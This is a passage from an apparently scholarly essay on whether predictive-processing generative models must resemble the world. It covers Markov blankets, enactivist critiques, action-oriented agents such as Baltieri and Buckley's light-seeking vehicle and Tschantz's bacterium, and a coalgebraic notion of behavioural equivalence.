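Unlike an isomorphism or a homomorphism, the synchronisation map need not preserve transitions. It depends only on long-run statistics, which systems with very different dynamics can share. In Da Costa and colleagues' equations for the minimal world, the internal and external quantities influence each other directly. Removing the term responsible eliminates this direct influence but leaves the long-run statistics and the map unchanged.

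The map comes closer to structural similarity. It is linear, so if one internal average lies midway between two others, the external value it maps to lies midway between the values they map to. But the map need not be one-to-one, and Facchin would object that a space of possible states is an abstraction that no brain contains at any given moment.

This reading also has trouble accounting for error. In the POMDP setting, an agent's generative model can be false, as when the agent trusts its broken heat receptor. Here the generative model *is* the steady-state distribution, the actual long-run statistics of the organism and its surroundings, so it cannot get them wrong. If we apply the same recipe to the broken receptor, whose firing carries no information about temperature, the map pairs every internal average with the same external average. It therefore assigns the agent the harmless belief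 that the temperature is about what it usually is, rather than its confident mistake. An internal state can still stray from its average on a particular occasion, but the agent cannot have a lasting false belief. Kiefer and Hohwy think there is arguably no genuine representation without misrepresentation, so they should not want to rest their case on this map.

### How many systems qualify?

The version with averages replaced an earlier, stronger one. In *Life as we know it* (2013), Friston argued that the internal states themselves will appear to encode correct beliefs about the outside. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) gives counterexamples to the central lemma of his proof. For some systems that meet the stated assumptions, no belief that depends only on the internal states makes the free energy description true. Where such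 a belief exists, it can differ from the true posterior by any amount.

They also found two definitions of a Markov blanket in the literature, and neither implies the other. One forbids direct influence between internal and external states, while the other requires them to be statistically independent given the blanket. In one of their four-variable systems, the internal and external states never act on each other directly but remain correlated even when the blanket state is fixed. Some papers further restrict how the parts may be coupled. Together with the ban on direct influence, this turns the system into a chain in which the sensory states no longer act directly on the internal ones, so it is doubtful whether they should be called sensory. Friston, Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), where they obtain a simple blanket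 by suppressing the coupling between sensory and internal states and between active and external ones. The chain lacks these same links, so the doubt about calling the states sensory remains.

Biehl and colleagues leave open whether the original argument can be repaired, and they exempt models that simply assume an agent that minimises free energy. They also accept that their counterexamples do not affect the newer version, which uses averages (strictly, they discuss the *most likely* internal state, which is the same as the average in the Gaussian case). But they object that the average internal state is a function of the blanket state, so it is unclear why the interior, rather than the blanket, should count as encoding the belief. The minimal world supports this objection. The averages there match perfectly, but the actual internal and external quantities have a correlation of only 1/3.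 The correlation between the blanket and the external quantity is about 0.58 in magnitude, so the blanket is the better predictor of what is outside.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often systems have a Markov blanket and meet the required restrictions on circulating flows. They studied weakly coupled linear systems with random noise, the simplest kind that can stay out of equilibrium as living things do. The conditions held only in a very narrow range of parameters, and systems within that range lack the asymmetries between perception and action expected in an organism.

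Their second result also concerns averages. A system may change in the direction that lowers free energy, on average across all the occasions when the blanket is in a given state. But the system's average state need not move that way on a particular run, because its movement also depends on the run's history. They compare the claim to the idea that a population maximises its fitness on average, from which we can predict little about what one animal will do next.

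These results are serious, but they do not rule out the synchronisation map. Aguilera and colleagues expect nonlinear systems to do no better, but their calculations cover only linear ones. The map also needs fewer conditions than they tested, because Da Costa and colleagues place no restriction on circulating flows. It still needs the blanket, and whether any animal has one is an empirical question. Researchers would have to record neural activity, the surroundings, and the receptors and muscles in between, then test for conditional independence and for the map. In 2021 Da Costa and colleagues described accounting for such data as an unsolved challenge.

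### From a statistical boundary to a real one

Even if a system is confirmed to have a Markov blanket, that blanket may not be a real boundary, as Jelle Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for reasoning about models. In a graph of variables, the blanket of one variable is the set of others that, once known, leaves the rest with no further information about it. Bruineberg and colleagues call these "Pearl blankets" and distinguish them from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between organisms and their environments. The mathematics establishes only Pearl blankets. They argue that treating a Pearl blanket as a Friston blanket requires further philosophical assumptions, because the location of a Pearl blanket depends on which variables the modeller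 includes.

Suppose rain in the mountains raises a river, and the river floods a cellar downstream. Once we know the river's level, we learn nothing more about the water in the cellar from the rainfall, so the river is a Markov blanket between them. If all three fluctuate around stable averages, a synchronisation map will probably exist too, and the average depth of water in the cellar will correspond to the average rainfall. But nobody concludes from this that the river is the cellar's sense organ, or that the cellar has beliefs about the rain.

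Friston answers such worries by pointing to the words "as if", which appear throughout the technical papers. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, a reply to Michael Kirchhoff's book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), he explains that the claim that the brain behaves as if it were inferring the causes of its sensations states a mathematical equivalence, which "lends itself to multiple interpretations". Kirchhoff argues that the brain counts as a probabilistic reasoner only under idealisation, like the physicist's spherical cow. Friston partly agrees. An astronomer can describe the moon's path exactly by treating it as a sphere with a position and a velocity, although landing there requires knowing about the craters. He thinks the description of neural dynamics as inference is likewise exact at a suitable scale, that of whole populations of neurons.

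This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it assumes that populations of neurons meet the conditions, which Aguilera and colleagues doubt. Nor can an equivalence open to several interpretations show that the interior contains a representation. On this reading the principle also applies to the cellar, so distinguishing the brain from the cellar requires looking at how the brain *uses* its internal states.

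### A model that the organism enacts

Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, start from how the organism uses its model. They distinguish two probability distributions that writers on predictive processing often treat as one. The first is the approximate posterior Q, which they call the recognition density. It is the organism's current best guess, encoded by its internal states. The second is the generative model, which the organism *enacts* rather than encodes, in the sense that its behaviour as a whole keeps it in the states that the model makes probable.

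Suppose a woman looks at the sky each morning and takes an umbrella when it is grey. An observer could write down a generative model for her in which grey skies make rain likely and wet clothes are very unlikely. According to Ramstead and colleagues, her head contains today's guess about rain, while the model describes the pattern of her dealings with the weather, including that she stays dry. The model is also partly a norm, because it specifies what ought to happen to a creature like her.

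They give two main reasons. The first is mathematical. Free energy is a function of sensory states and of the beliefs that internal states encode, and the generative model appears in it as the set of relations among these quantities. They argue that the brain therefore doesn't have to store the model as a further quantity. The second reason is that active organisms produce much of their own input. For example, nothing in the world corresponds to the articulated movement of a hand until somebody moves the hand. A model that predicts such a movement is more like a plan than a picture, and it often has a richer structure than the environmental process it deals with.

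But this position is closer to Gładziejewski's than it sounds. Ramstead and colleagues concede that internal states have an exploitable structural similarity to the environment, which organisms use to control action. They object only to calling these states the generative model, which they regard as a category error. A defender of structural representations could accept this correction and keep the same view, changing only what the representation is called.

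Their position is harder to defend when an agent learns, because Q then covers the parameters of the observation and transition rules as well as the present state of the world. The grid-world agents of Torresan and colleagues, for instance, kept what they had learned. If internal states encode Q, then in such an agent they also encode beliefs about how the world works, which is most of what people mean by a stored model. The model's overall form remains unencoded. The woman with the umbrella presumably has some lasting trace of the connection between grey skies and rain, and whether her internal model copies the world depends on the nature of that trace.

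### Doing without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and *Evolving Enactivism* (2017). They accept that inner states covary with things outside and that organisms exploit this, but they deny that covariation amounts to content, meaning something that could be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. They argue that nobody has explained how physical processes alone could turn covariation into content, which they call the *hard problem of content*. They respond that basic minds have no content, and that it arrives only with language and shared practices. On their view, a person's belief about rain may have content, but a bacterium's response to sugar does not.

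Thomas van Es reaches a related conclusion by examining scientific practice. Papers on the free energy principle often conflate the model a scientist builds of an organism with a model the organism itself has. He thinks the success of the scientist's model is no reason to believe that the organism has one. Adrian Downey, whom Dolega places among the radicals, treats talk of neural representations as a fiction useful to scientists.

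Another argument for treating these models as mere instruments is based on isomorphism. If an organism's behaviour stems from one particular generative model, a scientist who wants to recover that model needs one that matches it exactly, since an inexact match might describe a different model equally well. But scientists choose which behaviour to explain, where to draw the Markov blanket and what to leave out, depending on their interests. The woman may carry the umbrella as a walking stick, in which case a model about rain could fit the data and still be wrong about her. An exact match is therefore very unlikely. On this argument, we should keep such models for their predictions, without supposing that they describe anything inside the organism.

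Kirchhoff and colleagues have called this way of attacking realism a "literalist fallacy", because realists claim only that models are approximately true and will improve. The reply is that a model must represent its target before it can be approximately true of it, and that it does not represent the target without an isomorphism. This requirement is too strict, because an incomplete street plan of Paris is still a plan of Paris. Behaviour alone rarely identifies a single inner model, but this is a problem of evidence, which brain recordings could reduce. The argument against realism also concerns the relation between a scientist's model and the organism's, so even if it succeeded, the organism's model could still be isomorphic to the world.

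### Mechanism or vocabulary?

Dolega thinks the conservative and radical camps are close because of how a predictive hierarchy works. He points out, against Orlandi's view of early vision, that even the lowest level predicts the activity of the receptors by estimating what is causing it. Its individual units may be simple detectors, as a rat's place cells arguably are, but the level as a whole need not be one. If the higher levels count as models because of what they do, the lowest level does too.

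Conservatives have trouble explaining what the higher levels of the hierarchy represent. Each of these levels exchanges signals only with its neighbours. The causes it estimates for activity in the level below might be tigers, or they might just be signals from further down, in which case it represents another part of the brain. One can reply that the signals ultimately come from the senses, so the higher level models the world indirectly. Dolega finds this insufficient, because resemblance is too easy to find to settle what a level represents, and because some useful variables, such as tastiness, correspond to no fixed feature of the environment. He concludes that predictive processing does posit working models, but that it is too early to say how accurately their parts map onto the world, if they do at all.

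Much of the wider dispute seems to be about what "representation" means. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* distinguishes three things that people call representation. *Natural information* is mere covariation, as between smoke and fire. *Statistical encoding* compresses regularities in data. A representation in the full sense stands for something in particular, has effects that depend on what it stands for, and can be wrong by the system's own standards. The synchronisation map guarantees only covariation between averages, which the cellar also has. Ramstead and colleagues claim more than this for internal states, since organisms use them to control action, and Gładziejewski claims that they meet the full standard. Hutto and Myin could accept every recording and circuit diagram that Gładziejewski might produce and still deny that the states have content, so experiments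 on rats will not settle the disagreement.

Other parts of the dispute are about mechanism. If the generative model exists only in behaviour, a brain cut off from its surroundings should contain no lasting structure from which one could work out how the environment changes. If the model is something like a map, the brain should contain that structure and use it to guide behaviour when the environment is out of reach. Orlandi and Dolega also disagree about whether early visual areas estimate hidden causes or only respond to input. Neuroscientists could in principle test both points without agreeing on what to call the result.

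## The view that models are built for action and need not be accurate

Clark (2015), in *Radical Predictive Processing*, keeps inner models but expects them to be sparse, whereas Hutto and Myin want to explain basic minds without inner content. On what Clark calls the conservative reading of predictive processing, the brain reconstructs its surroundings in enough detail to "throw away the world" and plan with the reconstruction alone. On the radical reading, which he prefers, the brain learns the simplest model that will support the actions the organism needs, and relies for the rest on the body and on information the senses can supply when needed.

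Defenders of this view allow a model built for action to leave out features of the world, treat different states as the same, or describe the world falsely. The case for allowing the first two is much stronger than the case for allowing false descriptions.

### Catching a ball without working out where it will land

Clark draws on the psychologist James Gibson, who thought of perception as a way of staying in touch with the surroundings, not of gathering material for an inner picture. Clark's main example is a baseball fielder running for a fly ball. According to a proposal that Seville Chapman first made in 1968, she runs so that the ball seems to move at a constant speed through her visual field. This takes less computation than estimating the ball's position and speed, calculating its path and running to the landing point.

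School physics shows why this works. Ignore air resistance, and suppose the ball is flying straight towards a fielder who already stands where it will land after T seconds. If v is its horizontal speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, then after t seconds:

height of the ball = ½ g t (T − t)

distance from the fielder = v (T − t)

The ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from her is the tangent of the angle at which she looks up. If she is standing where the ball will land, the tangent equals gt / 2v, so it grows at a constant rate. The growth speeds up if the ball will land behind her and slows down if it will land in front of her. She can therefore run back when the growth speeds up and forward when it slows down, until the rate is steady, without estimating v, T or the landing point.

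Fielders who stand still and try to predict where the ball will land usually do badly, as one would expect if fielders catch balls by correcting their own movements. Clark also cites virtual-reality experiments, in which a ball can change course in mid-air, as evidence that fielders use this strategy.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks drew a similar lesson from mobile robots, which he summed up in the slogan that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again does not need to store what it saw. People also seem to look again rather than rely on memory. In an experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues that Clark describes, volunteers copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen while a device tracked their eyes. They looked at the pattern both before and after picking up a block, which suggests that they took in its colour at one glance and its position at another. When a program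 changed a block's colour while they were looking elsewhere, they mostly failed to notice.

Predictive processing, with its models at every level, may look like an odd partner for these ideas. Clark replies that minimising free energy already penalises elaborate models. Rearranging the formula for free energy gives:

F = D[ Q(s) ‖ P(s) ] − E_Q[ log P(o | s) ]

The second term contains the model's accuracy, or how probable the observation is given the agent's beliefs. The first is the model's complexity, which measures how far the agent has moved its beliefs from where they started. When s includes the model's parameters, each parameter the agent adjusts adds to the complexity. An agent that minimises F will therefore drop parameters that improve its predictions too little to offset the complexity they add.

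This supports less than it may seem to. The penalty favours the two-state model of the As and Bs over a four-state copy, and it can also favour a much simpler model that predicts slightly worse. But the formula covers everything the senses deliver, so in a varied world accuracy may still require a rich model. Clark relies on precision weighting to argue for frugality. While the fielder runs, her brain gives great weight to prediction errors about the ball's apparent motion and almost none to anything else, which selects a simple circuit. A moment later, when she decides where to throw, she may draw on much richer knowledge of the game. Clark accepts that brains have detailed models but denies that they use them when something simpler will do.

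### Agents whose models get the world wrong

Baltieri and Buckley (2017), in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, simulated a vehicle that finds a light without representing where the light is. It has a round body, two noisy light sensors and two motors, and it also senses the speed of each wheel. An accurate model would contain the positions of the vehicle and the light, and a rule for how brightness depends on distance. The vehicle's model has only four hidden variables, one for each reading: the light on the left and right, l₁ and l₂, and the speeds of the left and right wheels, m₁ and m₂. Two equations connect them:

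m₁ = l₂ + noise

m₂ = l₁ + noise

This model treats light on one side as if it turned the opposite wheel, the way wind turns a windmill. Nothing in the environment works like that, but the vehicle can make the predictions come true. When the light is on its left, the vehicle predicts that its right wheel will turn fast. The motor cancels the prediction error by speeding up that wheel, and the vehicle turns left towards the light. It accelerates as it gets closer, like the "aggressor", a vehicle that the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined with crossed connections between sensors and motors. Baltieri and Buckley ran ten vehicles from random positions and headings, varying the precisions by up to 20 per cent, and the vehicles still behaved this way.

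Free energy reached its minimum in under a tenth of a second, although the vehicle took about two seconds to reach the light. The model contains no goal of being near a light. Free energy is at its minimum once the wheel speeds match the light levels, and the vehicle approaches the light as a side effect. If each sensor is instead linked to the wheel on its own side, the vehicle moves away from the light.

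To move, the vehicle also has to discount accurate evidence that its wheels are not turning. When Baltieri and Buckley gave high precision to the wheel sensors and low precision to the link between light and wheels, the vehicle still tracked the light but did not move. It correctly perceived that its wheels were not turning, so the motors had no error to cancel.

Baltieri and Buckley grant that one could deny this agent has a generative model in the strict sense, since it cannot generate predictions in line with its sensory data. Ramsey would probably class it with the frog's bug detectors. Two crossed wires would produce much the same path. Baltieri and Buckley mention preliminary signs that their version copes better with noise because it smooths its inputs, but an agent can smooth an input without representing its cause.

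They found a more practical case in engineering. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller keeps some quantity at a target by responding to the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. More than 90 per cent of industrial controllers are of this type or a version without the derivative. In *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models* (2019), Baltieri and Buckley derive such a controller from active inference. Its model treats the controlled quantity x, with target η, as if it obeyed a linear equation:

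rate of change of x = −α (x − η) + noise

They set α to 100,000, so the model describes a world in which the car's speed returns to the target almost immediately on its own. A real car does not do this. The controller therefore predicts the target speed, keeps sensing a different one, and adjusts the throttle until the two match. The precisions of its sensory errors serve as the gains, the settings that engineers otherwise have to tune for each of the three terms.

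In the simulation, the target was 10 km/h, and the controller received noisy readings of the car's speed and acceleration. Baltieri and Buckley then applied an external force, such as wind, that the model leaves out. After a short transition, the car returned to its target speed. It recovered because the controller keeps adjusting the throttle as long as any error remains, so the throttle settles only at a position that offsets the force.

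This model also makes a different kind of false assumption, that an action changes a car's sensed speed and its rates of change all by the same amount. Baltieri and Buckley accept that this makes control less than optimal. The controller still works despite the error, but the error has no benefit except simplicity.

Modellers have described whisking in rodents in a similar way. Rats and mice sweep their whiskers back and forth, aiming the forward sweep at the distance where they expect an object. The simulated rodent's model predicts that the whiskers will touch something at the end of each sweep, which is false in open space. An unexpected contact, or the absence of an expected one, produces a prediction error, which the simulated animal reduces by changing the size of its sweep. The simulation reproduced the main ways in which real rodents adjust their whisking to expected and unexpected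 objects, though only qualitatively. The body probably contributes to this control too. *Active sensing* (2026) comments on a new study showing that the geometry of the rat's whisker system makes these movements simpler to control.

### How exploration shapes the model

The designers of these agents chose what the agents would believe. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, let their agents learn. They simulated a bacterium that looks for the source of a chemical, as *E. coli* does, by running straight ahead or tumbling into a new direction. The world and the agent's model of it compare as follows:

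| | World | Agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | position p, heading d, location c of the source | s, which is either pos or neg |
| Effect of running | p becomes p + d; d stays the same | next s is pos with probability r(s) |
| Effect of tumbling | d becomes a random direction; p stays the same | next s is pos with probability t(s) |
| Observation | positive gradient if the agent faces the source, negative if not | positive if s is pos, negative if s is neg |

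The agent cannot learn where it is, because its model has no variable for position. It learns only four probabilities: r(pos), r(neg), t(pos) and t(neg). With unlimited data, it would learn that r(pos) is close to 1 and r(neg) is close to 0, since a single run rarely changes whether the source lies ahead. Both values of t would be about one half, since a tumble may leave the agent facing any direction.

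Even with these ideal values, the model is not quite a homomorphic image of the world. A run that takes the agent past the source turns a positive gradient negative, so the outcome depends on where the agent is. Two agents facing the source, one half a step away and the other 400 steps away, can expect different outcomes from a run, but the model treats their situations as the same state, which a homomorphism does not allow.

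Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions during learning. Some agents acted at random. Others pursued only their goal of observing positive gradients, or only information. A fourth group combined the two by minimising *expected free energy*, which in this simulation means favouring actions with a high value of:

E[ log P(o) ] + E[ log Q(θ | s, o) − log Q(θ) ]

Here θ stands for the four probabilities. The first term is larger when the agent expects observations it prefers, and the second is larger when it expects to learn more about θ. After the learning phase, Tschantz and colleagues placed each agent 400 units from the source and gave it 1,000 steps. All the agents used the combined rule in this test, so any differences came from the models they had learned.

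The agents that pursued only their goal did worst. After 4,000 steps of learning, 36 per cent of them had models that produced no real progress towards the source, whereas every model from the other three groups produced some. Tschantz and colleagues examined one failed agent, which believed that in a positive gradient, running was less likely than tumbling to keep the gradient positive. It therefore kept tumbling and never collected the evidence that would have corrected it, a failure they call a *bad bootstrap*. An agent using the combined rule started from a similarly bad model and tumbled for about 900 steps. By then it had little left to learn from tumbling, so it tried running to gain information and soon found that it had been wrong.

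The information-seeking and random agents learned the most accurate models, where accuracy means closeness to the ideal two-state model, not to the full world. The combined group's models were significantly less accurate, yet this group learned to find the source in fewer steps than any other. Its agents had spent much of their time running up the gradient, so they learned more than the other groups about r(pos) and less about the other three probabilities. When Tschantz and colleagues reversed the preference, so that agents sought negative gradients, the combined group learned most about running in negative gradients.

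Accuracy also depends on which actions one counts. The agents that pursued only their goal had the least accurate models overall, but they made the smallest errors when predicting the results of actions they chose themselves. This is a doubtful merit, because an agent that only tumbles can become very good at predicting the results of tumbling.

### When is a false model good enough?

A false model works as well as an accurate one if its errors never change which action looks best. Ignoring curiosity, the simulated bacterium uses its four probabilities for only two comparisons. Running must look better than tumbling in a positive gradient, and worse in a negative one. The true values of r(pos) and t(pos) are about 1 and 0.5. An agent that puts them at 0.7 and 0.6 is wrong about both but still runs when it should. One that puts them at 0.4 and 0.5 is right about tumbling but stays where it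 is forever. This is presumably why a few of the models reached the source with their random starting values.

It is harder to show that a false model can do *better*. Tschantz and colleagues say that their agents behaved well "because of" their departures from the truth, not just in spite of them. Part of their argument is that an agent that ignores irrelevant facts learns faster and ends up with a simpler model. But the combined group did well because it learned the relevant probability sooner, which meant learning less about the others. The agents with more accurate models also learned to climb the gradient, given more time. So the result supports selective learning when time is short, but it gives no reason to prefer a false belief to a true one that is equally easy to learn.

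The rest of their case concerns preferences. The agent's model assigns positive gradients a higher probability than they would have for a passive observer, and the agent makes this come true by acting on it. The false assumptions in the models of the light-seeking vehicle, the cruise control and the whisking rodent help in the same way. In the simulated bacterium, however, the preference is separate from the four probabilities the agent uses to predict the effects of its actions, and errors in those predictions led to the bad bootstraps. One could equally describe the agent as having a goal and some roughly true beliefs about how to reach it.

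A false belief shaped by preference is useful only if the agent can act to make it true. *Neural representation in active inference* (Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated agent that estimates the angle of its finger and has a prior preference for the horizontal. The finger starts out vertical. If it can move, the estimate drifts towards the horizontal, which creates an error between the estimated and sensed angles, and the finger moves to remove that error. After about 100 steps, the finger is horizontal. If it cannot move, the estimate settles halfway between the true angle and the preferred one, and remains wrong.

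### From reflexes to imagination

Pezzulo and colleagues think that only some of an animal's models are frugal. They write that the brain learns generative models to get about in the world adaptively, "not (or not solely) to understand it". Some models serve loops of action and perception, in which the animal corrects itself from moment to moment. Others support planning and imagination, which require the animal to generate observations it isn't receiving. They also distinguish action-oriented models, which predict the outcomes of actions, from explicit models, which have variables for things such as objects, faces and people.

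Real bacteria belong at the reflexive end of this range. *Born to act* points out that signals from a bacterium's receptors pass directly to its molecular motor, so it cannot delay acting. An animal that plans must be able to delay action because it weighs future consequences. Pezzulo and colleagues leave open how evolution led from reflexive action to planning.

On this view, a model's hidden states need not resemble those of the world even when the model is explicit. For example, a person may believe that she is writing a sentence, which is a category, while the forces in her muscles vary continuously. This rules out an isomorphism but not a coarse-graining, since a category can merge many continuous states.

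The range is also compatible with Gładziejewski's account, since a model that supports planning could meet his condition of detachment, although the light-seeking vehicle's model cannot. One brain might contain both kinds of model, and Clark's fielder would need both to switch between a strategy that takes little computation and one that uses richer knowledge.

### Harder tasks and new ones

All these agents operate in very simple environments. *Predictive Processing in Cognitive Robotics* (2021), a review, classes the light-seeking vehicle and the simulated bacterium as basic proofs of concept and questions whether similar controllers would scale up. *Deep hybrid models* (2024) still describes hierarchical models in active inference as little studied, and notes that researchers have relied on neural networks as generative models for agents meant to handle complex data.

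How much this matters depends on the claim. *A coalgebraic perspective* cites the simulations to show that a model need not copy the structure of its environment, and one working example, however simple, is enough for that. The claim that brains mostly work this way needs more evidence. Tschantz and colleagues argue that complexity favours their view, because no organism could model a natural environment exhaustively and a richer world demands more selectivity. This is plausible, but their results do not test it, because in the larger state space they compared only information-seeking agents with random ones.

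A model fitted to one task may also fail at the next. Tschantz and colleagues concede that a fuller model might help if the new task requires unfamiliar patterns of movement. If the old patterns still work, as when someone who can walk learns to run, they expect a specialised model to speed up learning by narrowing the search.

Their bacterium illustrates both possibilities. If it has learned to climb the gradient and now has to flee the chemical, it should run in negative gradients and tumble in positive ones. It can switch at once, because the two comparisons it has already learned are enough to work this out. But if it has to return to a place it visited earlier, further learning won't help, because its model has no variable for position. The light-seeking vehicle has a similar limit. It contains no target brightness, and Baltieri and Buckley left behaviours such as keeping a set distance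 from the light to future models with richer assumptions. How much an agent's model can leave out therefore depends on the variety of things the agent may have to do, and some theorems tie the model's accuracy to the breadth of the agent's goals.

### The structure of the loop

Even the simplest of these models share some structure with the environment or with the agent's relation to it. The fielder's cue works because the ball's apparent acceleration depends on where it will land relative to her. The bacterium's two states approximate a coarse-graining of its world. Once the vehicle is moving, its wheel speeds follow the light on the opposite side, as its model predicts.

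Baltieri and Buckley defend the action-oriented view in *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops* (2019). They argue that generative models can and should describe the relations between actions and sensations that matter to the agent, rather than the world as it is in itself. They deny that this stretches the meaning of "generative model", since the mathematical definition stays the same. Ramstead and colleagues likewise describe the generative model as a control system.

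A model that fits only the world as one organism samples it might seem disconnected from the world that organisms share. Anderson, whose own view is close to Clark's, thinks Clark's position as stated could lead to idealism, the doctrine that reality depends on minds. Clark writes that organisms partly build the worlds they perceive by choosing where to look and what to do. But he adds that they must stay alive while doing so, and they cannot choose which conditions would kill them.

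The remaining disagreement with Gładziejewski is about which system the model resembles. A city map resembles the streets, which keep their layout whether or not anyone walks them. The light-seeking vehicle's equations hold only while the vehicle is running. If someone disconnected the motors, the wheels would no longer follow the light. The bacterium's probabilities fall between these two cases. They describe what would happen if it ran or tumbled, which depends on its body as well as its surroundings. But they remain true while the bacterium does neither.

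## The view that only the predicted observations have to match

The light-seeking vehicle and the simulated bacterium show that a useful model can differ from the world, but not by how much. Manuel Baltieri, who built the vehicle with Buckley, has since proposed a general answer with Filippo Torresan and Tomoya Nakai. In *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing*, they argue that the generative model and the generative process need only be behaviourally equivalent, that is, they must produce the same observations given the same actions, but their hidden states can differ.

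This view is meant to reconcile two claims from the literature, that brain and environment synchronise and that the model's structure can differ from the environment's. Both can be true if only the *behaviour* of the model and the environment has to synchronise. Behaviour here means a system's outputs over time, not what an animal does. The environment's outputs are the observations that reach the senses, and the model's outputs are its predictions of those observations.

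### Describing a system by what it shows

Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai use the theory of coalgebras, a branch of mathematics that computer scientists use to compare programs and machines. A coalgebra is a set of states with a rule that specifies what the system shows in each state and where it goes next. In the four-state world from the first section, the rule for state 1 is "show A, go to state 2". For a POMDP, the rule gives the probability of every observation in each state and the probability of every next state under each action.

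Coalgebra is named in contrast to algebra, which describes how to build complex things from simpler ones. Coalgebra starts instead with a whole system and records what comes out of it. *Universal Decision Learners* (2026) describes coalgebras as representing systems by how they evolve, "rather than by how they are constructed".

### A common image

*Graded Monad Coalgebras for Continuous-Time Transition Systems* (2026) describes two states as behaviourally equivalent if an outside observer cannot tell them apart. To show that they are equivalent, one looks for a third system and a homomorphism into it from each state's system, such that the homomorphisms send both states to the same place. This works because a homomorphism preserves what an observer can see of a state and where the state leads, so each state behaves exactly like its image.

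The four-state world and the six-state cycle, whose states a to f emit A, B, A, B, A, B, pass this test. Neither cycle maps onto the other, because four steps return only the four-state world to its start, and six steps return only the six-state cycle to its start. But both map onto the two-state cycle, which is their *common image*. States 1, 3, a, c and e map to the state that emits A, and the other five to the state that emits B. State 1 is therefore equivalent to a, c and e.

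One can also compare the cycles by pairing their states directly. A *bisimulation* is a pairing in which paired states show the same observation and always move on to paired states. If the cycles start together at 1 and a, they pass through twelve different pairs before returning to the first, and the two states in each pair show the same letter. For all the kinds of system that Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai consider, two states have a common image exactly when some bisimulation pairs them.

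A model also has to start in the right state, because equivalence holds between states. A six-state model that starts in b while the world starts in 1 predicts every letter incorrectly.

For many kinds of system, the third system can always be the *final coalgebra*. It has one state for every possible behaviour, and every system of that kind maps into it in exactly one way. For machines that emit letters and take no input, its states are the infinite sequences of letters. Both cycles map to the same two sequences, ABAB… and BABA…. For systems with no observable behaviour, the final coalgebra has only one state, because they all look alike from outside.

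### Matching hidden states

Comparing probabilistic systems first requires deciding what to compare. Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai consider hidden states, Bayesian beliefs about those states, and distributions over them that are not updated on observations.

To compare hidden states, let h map the world's states into the common image, and let h′ do the same for the model's. A world state s and a model state s′ are equivalent if, for every action a and every state t of the common image:

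M(s) = M′(s′)

the sum of T(s, a)(r) over all world states r with h(r) = t equals the sum of T′(s′, a)(r′) over all model states r′ with h′(r′) = t

States s and s′ give every observation the same probability, and the probability of moving into any given group of equivalent states is the same from s as from s′.

This condition does not require a copy, since it allows states to be merged in both the model and the environment, and the six-state cycle satisfies it. Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai still judge it too strict. Action-oriented models need not reproduce how the environment's hidden states change, and predictive processing compares probability distributions rather than particular hidden states.

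A coin can have a hidden bias that makes it land heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, with someone out of sight picking one of the two at random, with equal chances, before every flip. The flips are then independent, and each lands heads with probability 0.5, so a model with a single state that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 predicts as well as anyone could without seeing the bias. But the world has two states, one that makes heads 90 per cent likely and one that makes it 10 per cent likely, and the model's only state matches neither. Requiring hidden states to match would therefore rule out this model despite how well it predicts.

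### Matching Bayesian beliefs

An ideal observer of a POMDP has a belief about the hidden state, which it never knows, and updates that belief by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. A *belief MDP* is a new system whose states are these beliefs. Its transition rule gives the probability of each next belief, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the observations that would lead to it.

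The world and the model each give rise to a belief MDP. Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai count a belief z in one as equivalent to a belief z′ in the other when, under every action, z and z′ are equally likely to lead to each group of equivalent beliefs.

A belief MDP built this way gives an outside observer nothing to see, because the observations have been summed over. Suppose we put all the beliefs from two such MDPs into a single group. In both, the next belief falls into that group with probability 1, so the condition holds. A belief MDP for a coin is therefore equivalent to one for the weather, as long as they allow the same actions. Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai credit Nathaniel Virgo with pointing this out and conclude that the definition is too loose.

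If a system's output were its own state, a model whose states differed from the world's could never match the world, because equivalent states must have the same output. Using rewards as the output would work better, but active inference usually has no rewards.

### Matching distributions over states

The definition they choose relies on a construction from Silva, Bonchi and colleagues (2013), in *Generalizing determinization from automata to coalgebras*. The construction generalizes a standard technique for automata, simple machines that read a word letter by letter and then accept or reject it. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states. The technique replaces it with a deterministic automaton that accepts the same words and whose state at each step is the *set* of all the states the original could be in.

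For a POMDP, a probability distribution w over hidden states takes the place of the set. It gives each observation o an average probability, and each action a turns it into a new distribution:

P(o | w) = the sum of w(s) M(s)(o) over all s

next w(r) = the sum of w(s) T(s, a)(r) over all s

A distribution w over the world's states and a distribution w′ over the model's are equivalent if they meet two conditions:

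- P(o | w) = P(o | w′) for every observation o.
- After any action, the next distributions are again equivalent.

The second condition requires the test to hold at every step. Together, the conditions mean that the world and the model give the same probabilities for the observation at the end of every finite series of actions.

Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai think this definition "seemingly hits a sweet spot". It lets the model's hidden states differ in number and kind from the world's as long as the differences average out in the predictions. They read the first condition as the goal of minimising prediction error and argue that comparing distributions suits an agent that has only beliefs about the world.

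The coin with the redrawn bias supports their choice. The world's distribution gives each of the two biases a probability of 0.5, so the average probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Drawing a new bias leaves that distribution unchanged. The one-state model also assigns heads a probability of 0.5 and stays in its only state, so both conditions hold.

### When the bias stays fixed

Now suppose someone draws the bias once, before the first flip, and never changes it. The distribution starts at half and half, and since the hidden state never changes, the transition rule leaves it there. The average probability of heads is 0.5 at every step, and both conditions hold again. The definition therefore counts the one-state model as equivalent to this coin too.

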